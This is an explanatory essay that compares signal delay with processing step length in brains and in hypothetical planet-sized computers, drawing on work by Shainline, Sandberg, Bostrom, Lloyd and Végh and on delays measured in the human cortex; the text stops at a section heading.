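# Signal Delay and Processing Speed in Brains and Planet-Sized Computers

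## The two times being compared, and the simple calculation

Latency is the time between sending a signal and its arrival. Every brain and every computer has some, because its parts are some distance apart and signals travel at finite speed. The parts also take time to do their own work. A nerve cell responds to its inputs over some milliseconds (thousandths of a second), while a computer processor finishes an elementary operation in about half a nanosecond (a nanosecond is a billionth of a second). How much latency matters depends on its length relative to this working time. During a latency of a tenth of a second, a nerve cell can fire perhaps ten or twenty times, while a processor can complete about two hundred million elementary operations.

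The comparison comes up mostly in speculation about very large artificial minds. In the early 1990s, members of the Extropians mailing list, an early meeting place for transhumanists, discussed "Jupiter brains", giant computers that would house one vast intellect or a society of software minds. One participant, writing in *Upload/Download*, reports having long had doubts about the idea, arguing that a mind cannot be "of one mind" if light-speed delays leave much of it unaware of the current situation. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), on hypothetical minds powered by a star or a black hole, treats signal delay as a physical limit, since no engineering can make a signal travel faster than light. Nobody has built anything like this, but AI companies already spread single models over thousands of processors in a building, so a small version of the problem exists today.

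### How a neuron takes a step

A neuron, or nerve cell, collects input on branching fibers called dendrites and sends output along another fiber, the axon. The output is a voltage pulse called a nerve impulse, or "spike", which lasts one to two milliseconds according to Gerstner and Kistler's *Spiking Neuron Models*. The axon ends in synapses, the contacts through which the impulse affects other cells. A neuron in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, often connects to more than 10,000 others.

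A single impulse seldom decides anything. The receiving neuron adds up what arrives, and the sum leaks away as it builds. The textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, under *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, describes this with an electrical circuit. The cell membrane is a good insulator, so incoming charge accumulates on it as on a capacitor, but the insulation is imperfect and the charge slowly escapes. If $u$ is the voltage across the membrane, $u_{rest}$ its resting value, $I$ the input current, $R$ the resistance to leakage and $C$ the capacitance, then

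$$\tau_m \frac{du}{dt} = -(u - u_{rest}) + R\,I(t), \qquad \tau_m = RC.$$

The membrane time constant, $\tau_m$, sets how quickly a neuron's voltage returns to rest after input stops. The difference from rest shrinks in proportion to $e^{-t/\tau_m}$, so about 37% of it remains after one time constant and 5% after three. If enough input arrives close together, the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, and the voltage resets.

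The time constant is a reasonable candidate for a neuron's processing step because two inputs a few milliseconds apart reinforce each other, while two inputs a tenth of a second apart hardly interact. The textbook puts the constant at around 10 ms for a typical neuron. *In vitro characterization of intrinsic properties and local synaptic inputs* reports a mean of 15 ms from recordings of 25 cells in the motor cortex of macaques. The model in *Different resting membrane potentials in posterior parietal cortex and prefrontal cortex* uses 20 ms for excitatory cells, which make their targets more likely to fire, and 10 ms for inhibitory cells, which make them less likely to fire. In that model, a cell also cannot fire again for one or two milliseconds after a spike.

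The impulse then travels along the axon at a speed called the conduction velocity, and its delay is the length of the path divided by that speed. Thicker axons conduct faster, and so do axons with a fatty sheath called myelin, as *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* explains. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in an excerpt that AI Impacts published as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, gives 120 meters per second as the upper limit. For the thin, bare axons that run within the cortex, the simulation in *Decodable Spectral Structure of Input Noise in a Layered Cortical Spiking Network* assumes 0.3 meters per second, plus half a millisecond to cross the synapse. At that speed an impulse takes more than 3 ms to travel each millimeter, and in a brain wired only with such axons, a signal would take a third of a second to travel 10 cm.

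### How a processor takes a step

A processor chip is made of transistors, tiny switches that together perform logic and arithmetic. A clock coordinates them with regular ticks. After each tick, signals pass through a group of switches and settle. At the next tick, storage cells capture the result and pass it to the next group. The time between ticks is the clock cycle. Bostrom gives 2 gigahertz as the speed of a modern microprocessor, which is two billion ticks a second, or half a nanosecond per cycle. He compares this with a peak firing rate of about 200 per second for neurons, a difference of seven orders of magnitude.

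Brains have no such clock. Végh and Berki (2020), in *Do we know the operating principles of our computers*, contrast event-driven neurons, which respond whenever something arrives, with electronics, which works in discrete time steps and treats everything within one clock period as simultaneous. That makes the clock cycle the obvious choice of step for a computer, though a somewhat risky one.

Over distances longer than a chip or circuit board, computers send most of their data through optical fiber, strands of glass that carry pulses of laser light. Glass slows light to about 200,000 kilometers per second, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A pulse therefore travels 10 cm in one half-nanosecond cycle.

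Latency is distinct from bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* cites the standard formula for the maximum rate at which a noisy channel can carry data, $C = B \log_2(1 + S/N)$, where $B$ is the range of frequencies in use and $S/N$ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Engineers can raise $C$ with more power, a wider range of frequencies or more fibers, but none of these makes the first bit arrive sooner. Bandwidth may still matter more than latency for a large message. A gigabyte takes eight seconds to pass through a link of one gigabit per second, so a latency of a tenth of a second adds little to the total.

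### The latency ratio

The crossing delay is the one-way latency between the two most distant parts of a system that have to communicate. Dividing it by the duration of one processing step gives the latency ratio, which is the number of steps a part completes while a signal travels from the far end. Both quantities are times, so the ratio has no units. If every process in a system ran twice as fast, signals included, both times would halve and the ratio would stay the same. We can therefore use it to compare a slow brain with a fast computer.

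In 1945 John von Neumann, in his draft design for the early electronic computer EDVAC, proposed ignoring the time signals take to travel between components. Végh (2020) reconstructs his reasoning in *von Neumann's missing "Second Draft"*. Vacuum tubes about 30 cm apart exchange signals in roughly a nanosecond, a thousandth of the time the machine needed for one step. Von Neumann warned that ignoring travel time would be unsound for neurons, where conduction takes longer than the synapse does. Végh calculates a related ratio, which he calls dispersion, by dividing a typical transfer time between components (the geometric mean of the shortest and the longest) by the processing time. The ratio is 1% or less for EDVAC and close to 1 for recent chips, which on this measure are more like the brain than like EDVAC. Végh calls his estimates rough and somewhat arbitrary, and they concern single chips,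 so they support only order-of-magnitude claims.

The effect of a high latency ratio is easiest to see in a chain of two components. *Revising the classic computing paradigm and its technological implementations* (2020) diagrams such a chain in space and time. The first component works, its signal travels, and the second can begin only when the signal arrives, so the apparent processing time is longer than the physical one. If every step needs a result from the far end of the system, and the latency ratio is $r$, each step takes $1 + r$ times as long as it would without delay, and the components work for only $1/(1+r)$ of the time. They are idle about 1% of the time at a ratio of 0.01, half the time at a ratio of 1, and about 99.9% of the time at a ratio of 1,000.

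In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg compared signal delay with the length of a processing step in brains and very large computers. He assumes that delays in the human brain range from a few milliseconds to 100 ms and that neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so a step lasts 10 ms. The ratio of delay to step length is then between 0.1 and 10, which he calls "not far from unity". For a microprocessor, he assumes a step of one nanosecond and signals that travel at a tenth of the speed of light. They cross the chip in about 0.3 nanoseconds, so the ratio is about 0.3.

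Both ratios depend on the inputs chosen. Végh allows a full nanosecond for a signal to cross a chip about 3 cm wide, which gives a ratio of 2 with a 2 GHz clock. *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* (2019) likewise notes that a signal can no longer cross a chip within one clock period. For the brain, a 100 ms delay is five steps if a step is a 20 ms membrane time constant, but 100 steps if it is a 1 ms spike. With most of these choices, the ratios for the brain and the chip are both within about a factor of ten of 1.

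### The calculation at three scales

With a 2 GHz clock and light in fiber, the ratio for a larger system is simply its length divided by 10 cm.

A data center 100 meters across has a crossing delay of 0.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), or 1,000 cycles. *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* gives a similar figure, several hundred cycles, for a supercomputer the size of a stadium. A system that spans a continent, 4,000 km from end to end, has a delay of 20 ms, or 40 million cycles. A signal to the far side of the Earth, 20,000 km away over the surface, takes 100 ms, or 200 million cycles. A round trip doubles these delays. Real networks are slower still, because cables take detours and equipment along the way adds delay.

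| System | Crossing delay | Processing step | Latency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain (Sandberg) | a few ms to 100 ms | 10 ms | 0.1 to 10 |
| Chip (Sandberg) | 0.3 ns | 1 ns | 0.3 |
| Data center, 100 m | 0.5 µs | 0.5 ns | 1,000 |
| Continent, 4,000 km | 20 ms | 0.5 ns | 40 million |
| Far side of the Earth, 20,000 km | 100 ms | 0.5 ns | 200 million |

If the brain's ratio is about 1, a planetary mind's is some hundred million times worse. The worry is that its components would wait for one another almost all the time, or else work on information that is hundreds of millions of steps old.

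The planetary delay of 100 ms is no longer than the slowest delays Sandberg allows within a single human head. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* similarly notes that light circles the planet in 2/15 of a second, so communication delay on Earth becomes a problem only once minds speed up. Compared with the brain's slowest connections, the planet has a higher ratio of delay to step time entirely because the computer's step is 20 million times shorter. An electronic system 10 cm long would have a ratio of 1, much like a brain, because its faster signals roughly make up for its faster steps. The planet's ratio is 200 million because it is 200 million times longer than that system.

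### Three assumptions

The arithmetic is correct, but drawing a conclusion about minds from it requires three assumptions: that the clock cycle is the right step to compare with the signal delay, that the farthest parts must communicate at every step, and that a high ratio of delay to step time destroys a mind's unity.

A clock cycle is the shortest interval in which a processor produces a new result, but that result may be a single addition, and a neuron does more than that in one step. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supposes for the sake of argument that a computer needs 1,000 transistor operations in a row to capture the effect of one neural spike. If the step is 1,000 cycles, the planetary ratio falls from 200 million to 200,000, and the data center's falls to 1. Végh and Berki describe simulations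 of neural tissue in which the artificial neurons compute freely within a time slot and exchange results only at its end. Such a slot is about a million times longer than the clock cycle, and using it as the step gives the planet a ratio of 200. The choice of step can change the answer by a factor of a million, far more than any uncertainty about the speed of the signals.

The formula $1/(1+r)$ holds only if every step waits for a signal from the far end. Suppose instead that the parts of a planetary system need to exchange signals only once in a billion cycles. They would work for half a second and then wait a tenth of a second, so they would be idle for a sixth of the time. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence (2023)* likewise makes the limit depend on the task. The distance between an agent's main computing elements caps the speed of responses that draw on information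 from all of them. One-way links to distant sensors delay incoming data without slowing the computation inside. How often a mind has to combine all its information depends on its design and can't be worked out from the length of its cables.

A system with a high ratio does not obviously lose its unity. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* argues that it does, using human history as the example. When news took months to cross a continent, the delay was more than a billion times the basic unit of thought, which the essay puts at about a millisecond. Local groups produced new ideas faster than the ideas could spread, so cultures and languages split. A planetary computer with a ratio of 200 million would not be far from that range. The analogy is suggestive but loose, because the people of distant villages were never one mind, and copies of one program might stay synchronized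 by means that villages lacked. Sandberg draws the milder conclusion that large systems remain possible but, like the Web, have latencies that are long compared with their local processing times.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these assumptions. Physical calculation gives the minimum for every delay and shows how large a system can be at a given speed, but it can't determine which step to use. Measurements in brains can replace Sandberg's rough range with real delays and time constants, and show what ratio is compatible with a working mind. These measurements describe only one design, so the brains of other species are useful too. Signals in whale and elephant brains travel farther through much the same kind of cell, so if size is a disadvantage, these brains might show it. Measurements of working computers provide actual network delays, and also the time an AI system takes to produce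 something more meaningful than the arithmetic done in one clock tick.

Researchers can test how often distant parts must communicate by training or running a model over slow links and measuring how much worse it gets. These experiments use today's models, so they are weaker evidence about minds with other architectures. Researchers can also use formal arguments to prove that no system with a given delay, whatever its design, could guarantee certain results, provided one accepts the arguments' definition of acting as a single system. Design studies of very large minds are the most speculative, but they are useful for working out how a system might be organized if its parts did not act in step at all.

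## Physical calculations of how large a system can be at a given speed

One can also fix the latency ratio at 1 and solve for the system's size. A signal must then cross the whole system within one processing step, so shorter steps mean a smaller system. Several authors have done this calculation, with steps ranging from the period of a slow brain rhythm down to the shortest time in which physics allows a bit to flip. Their arithmetic is much the same, but their answers differ because they choose different steps and signal speeds.

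### Shainline's condition

Jeffrey Shainline's *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* (2018) gives the most detailed calculation. Shainline works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on "optoelectronic" hardware, in which electronic neurons compute and light carries signals between them. He starts from the view in neuroscience that neurons share information by briefly firing in rhythm, with small groups firing at high frequencies and wider regions at lower ones. He then asks how far apart two neurons can be and still join the same rhythm.

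Suppose one neuron fires, and a second fires a time $\Delta t$ later. A signal moving at speed $v$ covers a distance $v\,\Delta t$ in between, so the first spike can have helped to cause the second only if the neurons are no farther apart than that. In a rhythm of frequency $f$, one period lasts $1/f$. For one neuron to draw another into the rhythm within a single period, the distance $d$ between them must satisfy

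$$d \le v/f.$$

The crossing delay is $d/v$, and the step here is one period of the rhythm, so the condition amounts to a latency ratio of at most 1.

Shainline then counts the neurons within reach, which he calls the neuronal pool. If each neuron has width $w$, a line of length $v/f$ holds $v/(wf)$ of them, and a sheet that long on each side holds

$$N = \left(\frac{v}{wf}\right)^2.$$

For a solid block the exponent is 3. $N$ includes every neuron that could synchronize, whether or not it does so at a given moment. Under this formula, doubling the frequency reduces $N$ to a quarter in a sheet and an eighth in a block.

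### The check against the brain

Shainline tests the formula on the human cortex, which has an unfolded area of about 0.095 square meters. It contains 16 billion neurons, so each takes up a square about 2.4 micrometers on a side. He uses a signal speed of 2 m/s and a frequency of 6 Hz, the middle of the theta band of brain rhythms (4 to 8 Hz). Many neuroscientists think this band helps to combine information across the cortex. A signal then travels 33 cm in one period, and the formula gives 19 billion neurons, close to the actual 16 billion.

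This agreement is less impressive than it looks. Shainline gets the width $w$ by dividing the area of the cortex by its number of neurons, so the number of neurons cancels out of the comparison. The comparison is then only between two lengths, the 33 cm a signal covers in one period and the 31 cm side of a square with the area of the cortex.

The 33 cm figure depends on the assumed frequency and signal speed. Within the theta band, the count ranges from 11 billion neurons at 8 Hz to 43 billion at 4 Hz. The choice of speed matters more. At 13 m/s, a speed that researchers have measured in the human brain, the signal covers more than 2 meters and the count rises about 42 times, to some 800 billion. At 0.3 m/s, a typical assumption for thin axons without myelin, the count falls to about 430 million, less than 3% of the cortex. Shainline's 2 m/s is a reasonable figure between these, but other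 reasonable speeds would have given counts far from the cortex's actual number of neurons.

The geometry is also approximate. The cortex is folded inside the skull, and its long axons cut through the interior, so the most distant neurons are closer together than they would be in a flat sheet. On the other hand, Shainline allots the whole period to signal travel and leaves no time for processing by the neurons along the way. He uses a formula for random networks to show that in a network of a million neurons, each needs over a thousand connections to keep the average path between two neurons to two links. With 16 billion neurons and 10,000 connections each, the same formula gives an average path of about 2.6 links. If every link also adds a delay of one membrane time constant, or 10 to 20 ms, processing takes up roughly 25 to 50 ms of the 167 ms period. This is only a rough estimate because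 the cortex is not a random network.

The check shows that a ratio around 1 is compatible with the brain's size and its slower rhythms, but it can't establish that signal delay determined that size.

### Replacing axons with light

Light travels at 300,000 km per second, 150 million times faster than Shainline's cortical signals. At 1 MHz, or a million cycles per second, it covers 300 meters per cycle. A square with sides of that length has an area of about 100,000 square meters, roughly that of a large data center. Light covers 75,000 km per cycle at 4 Hz and 37,500 km at 8 Hz, and Shainline concludes that a system with the brain's slow rhythm could be as large as the Earth. Regions the size of a data center would combine their own information every microsecond, while the whole system would do so several times a second. If the whole system ran at 6 Hz, each region would complete about 170,000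 cycles during one cycle of the whole.

Components that use light are bulky because it is hard to make them smaller than a wavelength. Shainline puts the width of an optoelectronic synapse at 19 micrometers, nearly a thousand times the width of a synapse in the brain. But signals in the optical system travel so much faster that, at the same frequency, it can still have about ten billion times as many synapses within reach. He says cooling equipment and cables might reduce the advantage to a factor of 100,000.

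That advantage holds only while the frequency stays the same. At 1 MHz, a square 300 meters on a side has room for about 250 trillion synapses of this width, compared with some 160 trillion in the human cortex. The system then has about as many synapses as a cortex but a rhythm 170,000 times faster, so the whole advantage of light has gone into speed. A designer can use faster signals to build a larger mind or a faster one, but at any given signal speed, a larger mind must have a slower rhythm.

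In *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V*, Shainline, Chiles and colleagues (2018) give a much higher figure of 100 trillion neurons, each with many synapses, for the same area and frequency. They also estimate that a silicon wafer 30 cm wide would hold about a million neurons. A single layer of such wafers covering 100,000 square meters would hold only 1.4 trillion neurons, so 100 trillion would take about 70 layers at that density. The area a signal can reach is much more certain than the number of neurons engineers could fit into it.

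Signal delay is a minor problem for a fast artificial system that is no larger than it needs to be. *Optoelectronic Intelligence* (Shainline, 2020) outlines a system with about as many neurons as the human cortex, on 10,000 wafers in a volume two meters on a side. It would run at 30,000 times the speed of the brain, with its fastest local rhythms at 20 MHz. Light in glass crosses two meters in 10 nanoseconds, a fifth of one 20 MHz cycle, so the latency ratio is 0.2. Nobody has built this system, and in 2020 the light sources were still far too inefficient. The first on-chip optical link from Shainline's group had an efficiency of five in ten million, while large systems would need about one in a thousand.

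### The planetary case

Shainline's figures for the Earth assume that signals travel through a vacuum and only need to go one way. He acknowledges that synchronization may require the second neuron's spike to get back to the first within the same period, which would halve the maximum distance. Light is also a third slower in fiber than in a vacuum. The table lists the fastest rhythm at which a signal can cross systems of different sizes within one cycle.

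| System | One way, vacuum | Round trip, vacuum | One way, fiber | Round trip, fiber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit, 10 cm | 3 GHz | 1.5 GHz | 2 GHz | 1 GHz |
| Data center, 100 m | 3 MHz | 1.5 MHz | 2 MHz | 1 MHz |
| Continent, 4,000 km | 75 Hz | 37.5 Hz | 50 Hz | 25 Hz |
| Far side of the Earth, 20,000 km | 15 Hz | 7.5 Hz | 10 Hz | 5 Hz |

A network the size of the Earth is therefore barely fast enough for a theta rhythm. A round trip in fiber fits only the lower part of the band, below 5 Hz. Elsewhere in the 2018 paper, Shainline is more cautious and says that networks of this size can communicate at close to 1 Hz.

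If a planet-sized computer runs at 6 Hz, the 100 ms that a signal takes to cross it in fiber gives a latency ratio of 0.6. If each step instead lasts 10 ms, the interval between a neuron's fastest spikes, the ratio is 10, the top of the range that Anders Sandberg gives for the human brain. Either way, a planet running at the brain's speed has about the same latency ratio as the brain, compared with 200 million at 2 GHz. If a signal must finish crossing the system in every cycle, a planet-wide mind can run barely faster than a human being. Compared with a 6 Hz rhythm, a continental mind can run about four to eight times as fast, and one in a data center well over 100,000 times as fast.

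### Solid spheres and their heat

Sandberg's calculation, in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, concerns a solid sphere instead of a network spread over a surface. Light needs a time $2R/c$ to cross a sphere of radius $R$, where $c$ is the speed of light. If that has to fit into a step of length $t$, then

$$R < \frac{tc}{2},$$

or $tc/4$ if an answer has to come back. For a radius of 6,000 km the shortest step is 0.04 seconds, which is 25 Hz, or 12.5 Hz with an answer. This is faster than the 15 Hz in the table mainly because the signals go straight through the middle, a path of 12,000 km. For a step of one nanosecond, the radius can be no more than 15 cm.

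These are worst cases. Sandberg also gives the average delay between two random points in the sphere, $36R/35c$, which is about half the maximum. In the planet-sized sphere that is about 21 ms, so an average pair of parts could exchange one-way signals at nearly 50 Hz. A designer could reduce the average signal delay further by putting the parts that communicate most next to each other.

Heat also limits the size of a system, and slower systems can be larger. A sphere that cools only by radiating from its surface can have a radius of at most $3\sigma T^4/P$, where $T$ is its temperature, $P$ is the heat it produces per unit of volume, and $\sigma$ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant. Even near 3,600 K, where ordinary matter melts, Sandberg finds a maximum radius of 29 cm for material that produces heat like a current processor, and 2 km for material that produces heat like a brain. For quantum-dot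 logic, a hypothetical technology, the limit is 470 meters at full speed. Slowing the operations to 3% of full speed reduces the heat to a thousandth and raises the limit to 470 km. Pumped coolant allows larger systems, but the pipes take up room and lengthen the signal paths. These limits make a solid planet of fast processors implausible even if delay did not matter, but data centers on a planet's surface could still form a network, since each can get rid of its own heat.

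### Bostrom's volumes

In *Superintelligence*, in the passage that AI Impacts reprinted, Bostrom sets a stricter requirement. Any two parts of the system must be able to exchange a signal and an answer within 10 ms. He finds that a biological brain would have to be smaller than 0.11 cubic meters, while an electronic system could fill $6.1 \times 10^{17}$ cubic meters, about the volume of a dwarf planet and eighteen orders of magnitude more. (The online reprint has lost the exponents and units, so the figures there look garbled.)

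Both numbers can be reconstructed from a 10 ms round trip, which allows 5 ms each way. At 120 m/s, Bostrom's upper limit for axons, an impulse travels 60 cm in 5 ms, and a sphere 60 cm across has a volume of 0.11 cubic meters. Light in a vacuum travels 1,500 km, which would give a volume of $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ cubic meters, three times his figure. His figure corresponds to a sphere about 1,050 km across and signals at 70% of the speed of light, slightly faster than light in fiber. The two volumes he gives differ by eighteen orders of magnitude because the larger sphere is about 1.75 million times wider and volume grows with the cube of width.

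The biological figure of 0.11 cubic meters, more than 80 times the volume of a human brain, depends heavily on the fastest axons. Shainline notes that the densely connected cortex has no space for axons thick enough to conduct at over 100 m/s. At his figure of 2 m/s, an impulse travels 1 cm in 5 ms, and the largest brain that meets Bostrom's requirement has a volume of about half a cubic centimeter. A human brain with such slow connections would be more than 2,000 times too large. Either the important long connections are much faster than 2 m/s, or a brain can function as one unit without a 10 ms round trip between all its parts.

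### The shortest possible step

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd used quantum mechanics to derive how short a step can be. A system with average energy $E$ needs at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ (where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$) to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. More energy allows a faster flip. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) still uses this limit and applies it to living things as well as computers.

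Lloyd applied it to an imaginary "ultimate laptop", one kilogram of matter in one liter, with all its mass available as energy for computing. It could perform about $5 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second on $2 \times 10^{31}$ bits, so each bit could flip some $10^{19}$ times a second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the 10 cm machine. The ratio of communication time to flip time is therefore about $10^{10}$, fifty times the ratio for the planet with 2 GHz processors. The comparison is purely theoretical, since Lloyd says the laptop's memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion.

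In *Black Hole Computers*, Lloyd and Ng (2004) explain the ratio by noting that light travels $3 \times 10^{-12}$ meters during one flip, about the distance from one particle to the next. The ratio is therefore roughly the number of particles in a line across the machine. Sandberg's analysis leads to the same rule for ordinary components, because a component can't complete a cycle faster than light can cross it. If all the parts of a system run at that limit, its latency ratio is about equal to the number of parts in a line across it. Any large machine whose parts run as fast as possible will therefore have a high ratio.

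Lloyd next imagines compressing the laptop. Its energy and total number of operations per second stay the same, but it has room for fewer bits, so each bit has more energy and flips faster. At the extreme, the one-kilogram laptop becomes a black hole about $10^{-27}$ meters in radius with $4 \times 10^{16}$ bits. A signal gets around it in about a fifth of the time a bit takes to flip. Lloyd and Ng describe the black hole as a single unit that executes its instructions one after another, whereas regions of the uncompressed laptop work almost independently.

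Lloyd calls the ratio the degree of parallelization. He recommends a large volume for tasks that divide into many independent parts and a compact one for tasks in which each step needs the result of the last. The two machines perform the same number of operations per second, although one has a ratio of $10^{10}$ and the other 0.2. A high ratio lowers the error rate a machine can tolerate, because the machine has to expel its errors through its surface. The highest tolerable rate is about the inverse of the ratio, or one error in ten billion operations for the laptop.

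### Végh's argument about real computers

Working computers have gone through a mild version of this change. *Revising the classic computing paradigm and its technological implementations* quotes a passage from von Neumann's 1945 draft in which he notes that a signal travels 300 meters during a one-microsecond processing step, the same distance Shainline gives for 1 MHz. Von Neumann added that steps of a hundredth of a microsecond or less would undermine his case for ignoring travel time. Light covers 3 meters in a hundredth of a microsecond, and 15 cm in one cycle of a 2 GHz processor.

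Végh (2020), in *Introducing temporal logic to computer science*, argues that data in processors have long taken more time to arrive than to process, and that the theory of computing never adjusted. Clock speeds rose about a millionfold, while the components and the wires between them stayed centimeters long. Végh and Berki (2022), in *On the Role of Speed in Technological and Biological Information Transfer for Computations*, compare computers with the brain. Signals travel several million times faster in electronics than in nerves. The first computers had the full benefit of that speed because their steps took about a millisecond, as neurons' do. Engineers have since made the steps millions of times shorter, which has offset the advantage of faster signals.

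Végh also gives a formula for how much the delay lengthens a computation. If $R$ is the transfer time divided by the processing time $T_p$, two operations in a row have an apparent duration of $T_p\sqrt{R^2 + (2+R)^2}$, which is about 3.2 processing times when $R$ is 1. The formula treats distance as a second dimension at right angles to time and measures the diagonal. A clock beside the machine would show $(2+R)\,T_p$, or 3 processing times for the same $R$. At high ratios the formula's result is about 40% too long, which hardly matters next to ratios in the millions.

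Végh's practical conclusions have held up less well than the history. In 2020 he wrote that training neural networks, which he counts among the worst workloads for conventional machines, runs into problems with just a couple of dozen processors. AI companies now use thousands, though transfer times did not shrink to make this possible. Végh assumes that a processor sits idle while its data travel, but engineers can avoid much of that waiting by sending one batch of data while the processor works on another, and by arranging the work so that distant processors need each other's results less often.

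### The assumption of a one-cycle deadline

These size limits require a signal to cross the system within one step. Sandberg says there is a maximum size if the parts have to stay synchronized, but that larger systems can exist as hierarchies of smaller units, each synchronized internally. Lloyd does not require this, because he is only measuring how parallel a computation is. Shainline and Bostrom come closer to claiming that a system beyond the limit stops being one unit. Shainline says so most directly about the asteroid belt, where light can take several seconds to get from one body to another. He thinks computers there with rhythms of 1 kHz or more would be separate minds, and their messages would be like speech between people.

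He argues for the deadline by answering the objection that a neuron could send out a steady train of spikes and bring a second neuron to the same frequency at any distance, only with a lag. He replies by analogy that a signal more than one period late does not help to integrate information efficiently, just as a network with long paths between its nodes does not. This argument concerns efficiency. A system that combines its information slowly may be worse at some tasks, but that does not show it has split into several minds. Showing that would require a theory of what makes something a single mind, and some researchers have tried to derive formal bounds of this kind for consciousness.

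The maximum size of a system also depends on how much signal delay is allowed. Shainline allows 167 ms for a one-way signal in the brain, and Bostrom in effect allows 5 ms. With signals traveling through optical fiber, a system could span the whole Earth under the first limit but only 1,000 km under the second. Neither limit is based on observations of a mind losing its unity because its signals were too slow. The human brain is the only system that everyone agrees acts as a single mind, and whether it meets either limit depends on the actual speed of its long connections.

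## Measured delays and time constants in the human brain

Doctors have timed signals along the brain's long connections in people with epilepsy. When drugs fail to control a patient's seizures, surgeons may implant electrodes to find out where the seizures begin. The team then sends a pulse of current, about a millisecond long, through two neighboring electrode contacts and records the voltage at contacts elsewhere in the brain. They repeat the pulse up to 40 times, usually once a second, and average the recordings so the response stands out from the background activity.

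The pulse triggers impulses in nearby axons, and a response appears where those axons end. It usually has a sharp early peak, 10 to 50 ms after the pulse, followed by a slower wave. Researchers use the early peak to time direct connections. This peak comes later at more distant sites, as expected if the impulses go straight there. The slow wave probably also involves indirect routes through deeper parts of the brain.

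### Separating travel time from response time

The peak comes later than the impulses themselves, because the receiving neurons take some milliseconds to respond. Lemaréchal, Jedynak and colleagues (2022), in *A brain atlas of axonal and synaptic delays*, used a model to separate travel time from response time. The model describes each region by equations for the average activity of three groups of neurons. A pulse enters the first region, and its impulses reach the second after an axonal delay $d$. Synapses there turn the impulses into a voltage that rises and decays with a time constant $\tau$. For a single synaptic stage, the voltage from time $d$ onward is proportional to

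$$\frac{t-d}{\tau}\,e^{-(t-d)/\tau},$$

which peaks at $t = d + \tau$. The time of the peak therefore gives only the sum of the delay and the time constant. The shape of the curve helps to separate them, because a longer delay shifts the whole curve while a longer time constant also stretches it. The full model has several such stages with feedback between them, and a computer program searches for the values that best reproduce each recording.

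The researchers applied this to 774,445 responses from 780 patients in F-TRACT, a database of recordings from 25 epilepsy centers. They kept the 78% of fits that matched the recordings well. In patients over 15, the median axonal delay between two regions was 10.2 ms, and 16% of the delays were longer than 20 ms. The median path was 43 mm long and the median speed was 3.9 m/s. The median time to the peak was 37 ms, so treating the peak as the signal's arrival would underestimate the speed as 1.1 m/s.

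Delays vary a good deal between pairs of regions. Among the pairs that the team could measure in both adults and children, the adult median was 9.5 ms, and half the pairs were within 5.5 ms of it. Signals took about 5 ms to travel from part of Broca's area, which is important for producing speech, to the region containing Wernicke's area, which is important for understanding it, and about 6 ms to return. From another part of Broca's area, they took 17 ms to reach the parietal lobe on the same side and 26 ms to reach the underside of the opposite frontal lobe. The insula, a fold of cortex that belongs to several large networks, had delays under 10 ms to and from almost every region on its own side.

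The brain does not meet Bostrom's requirement of a 10 ms round trip between any two parts. More than half of the measured one-way delays exceed 5 ms, and even the round trip between Broca's and Wernicke's areas takes about 11 ms in the axons alone. Shainline's limit of one theta cycle, or 167 ms, is long enough for any of these connections.

### How certain the speed is

Lemarechal presented an earlier analysis of the same database, covering 301 patients and about 90,000 responses, in *Dynamic causal modeling of cortico-cortical evoked potentials*. It gave a much shorter median delay of 2.9 ms, with only 16% of delays above 10 ms and 4% above 20 ms, and a median speed of 13 m/s. The 2022 paper supersedes it, but the median delay more than tripled between the two analyses, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the data and the fitting.

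A separate estimate weakly supports the older figure. In *Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus*, Nakae, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) stimulated the cortex of 14 patients under general anesthesia during brain surgery and calculated a speed of 13.2 m/s from the slope of latency against distance. Using the slope removes any fixed response time, which adds the same amount at every distance. But distance explained less than 5% of the variation in latency, so the slope is very uncertain. Errors in the distances would also flatten the slope and make the speed look too high.

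van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, found lower speeds in 74 patients aged 4 to 51. In adults, the early peak typically came after 20 to 30 ms. Dividing path length by that time gave 3 to 6 m/s for long tracts and 2 to 3 m/s for the short fibers between neighboring folds of cortex. These figures include the response time of the receiving neurons, so the axons themselves must be faster. The current from the pulse also swamps the recording for about 9 ms, and the team discarded that period. Any response that peaked within it would have gone unseen.

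In children, the peak on the longest tracts came after 45 to 55 ms, nearly twice the adult time. Lemaréchal and colleagues found a much smaller difference, with a median axonal delay of 11.0 ms in patients under 15 and 9.5 ms in older patients. They found no significant difference in synaptic time constants. If van Blooijs and colleagues are right about the delays, the latency ratio on a child's long connections may be almost double an adult's, but nobody thinks this makes a child's mind less unified.

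Recordings from epilepsy patients may not represent healthy brains. Novitskaya, Dümpelmann and Schulze-Bonhage point out in *Physiological and pathological neuronal connectivity in the living human brain* (2023) that doctors place electrodes where they suspect seizures begin, and that both the disease and its drugs can affect the results. Lemaréchal and colleagues tried to limit these effects by excluding the 20% of contacts with the most epileptic activity. van Blooijs and colleagues compared latencies inside and outside the areas where seizures began and found no consistent difference. Epilepsy is probably a smaller source of error than the model. If the fit had attributed 5 ms more of the 37 ms peak to travel and 5 ms less to the synapses, the median delay would have been about 50% longer.

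### Axon thickness

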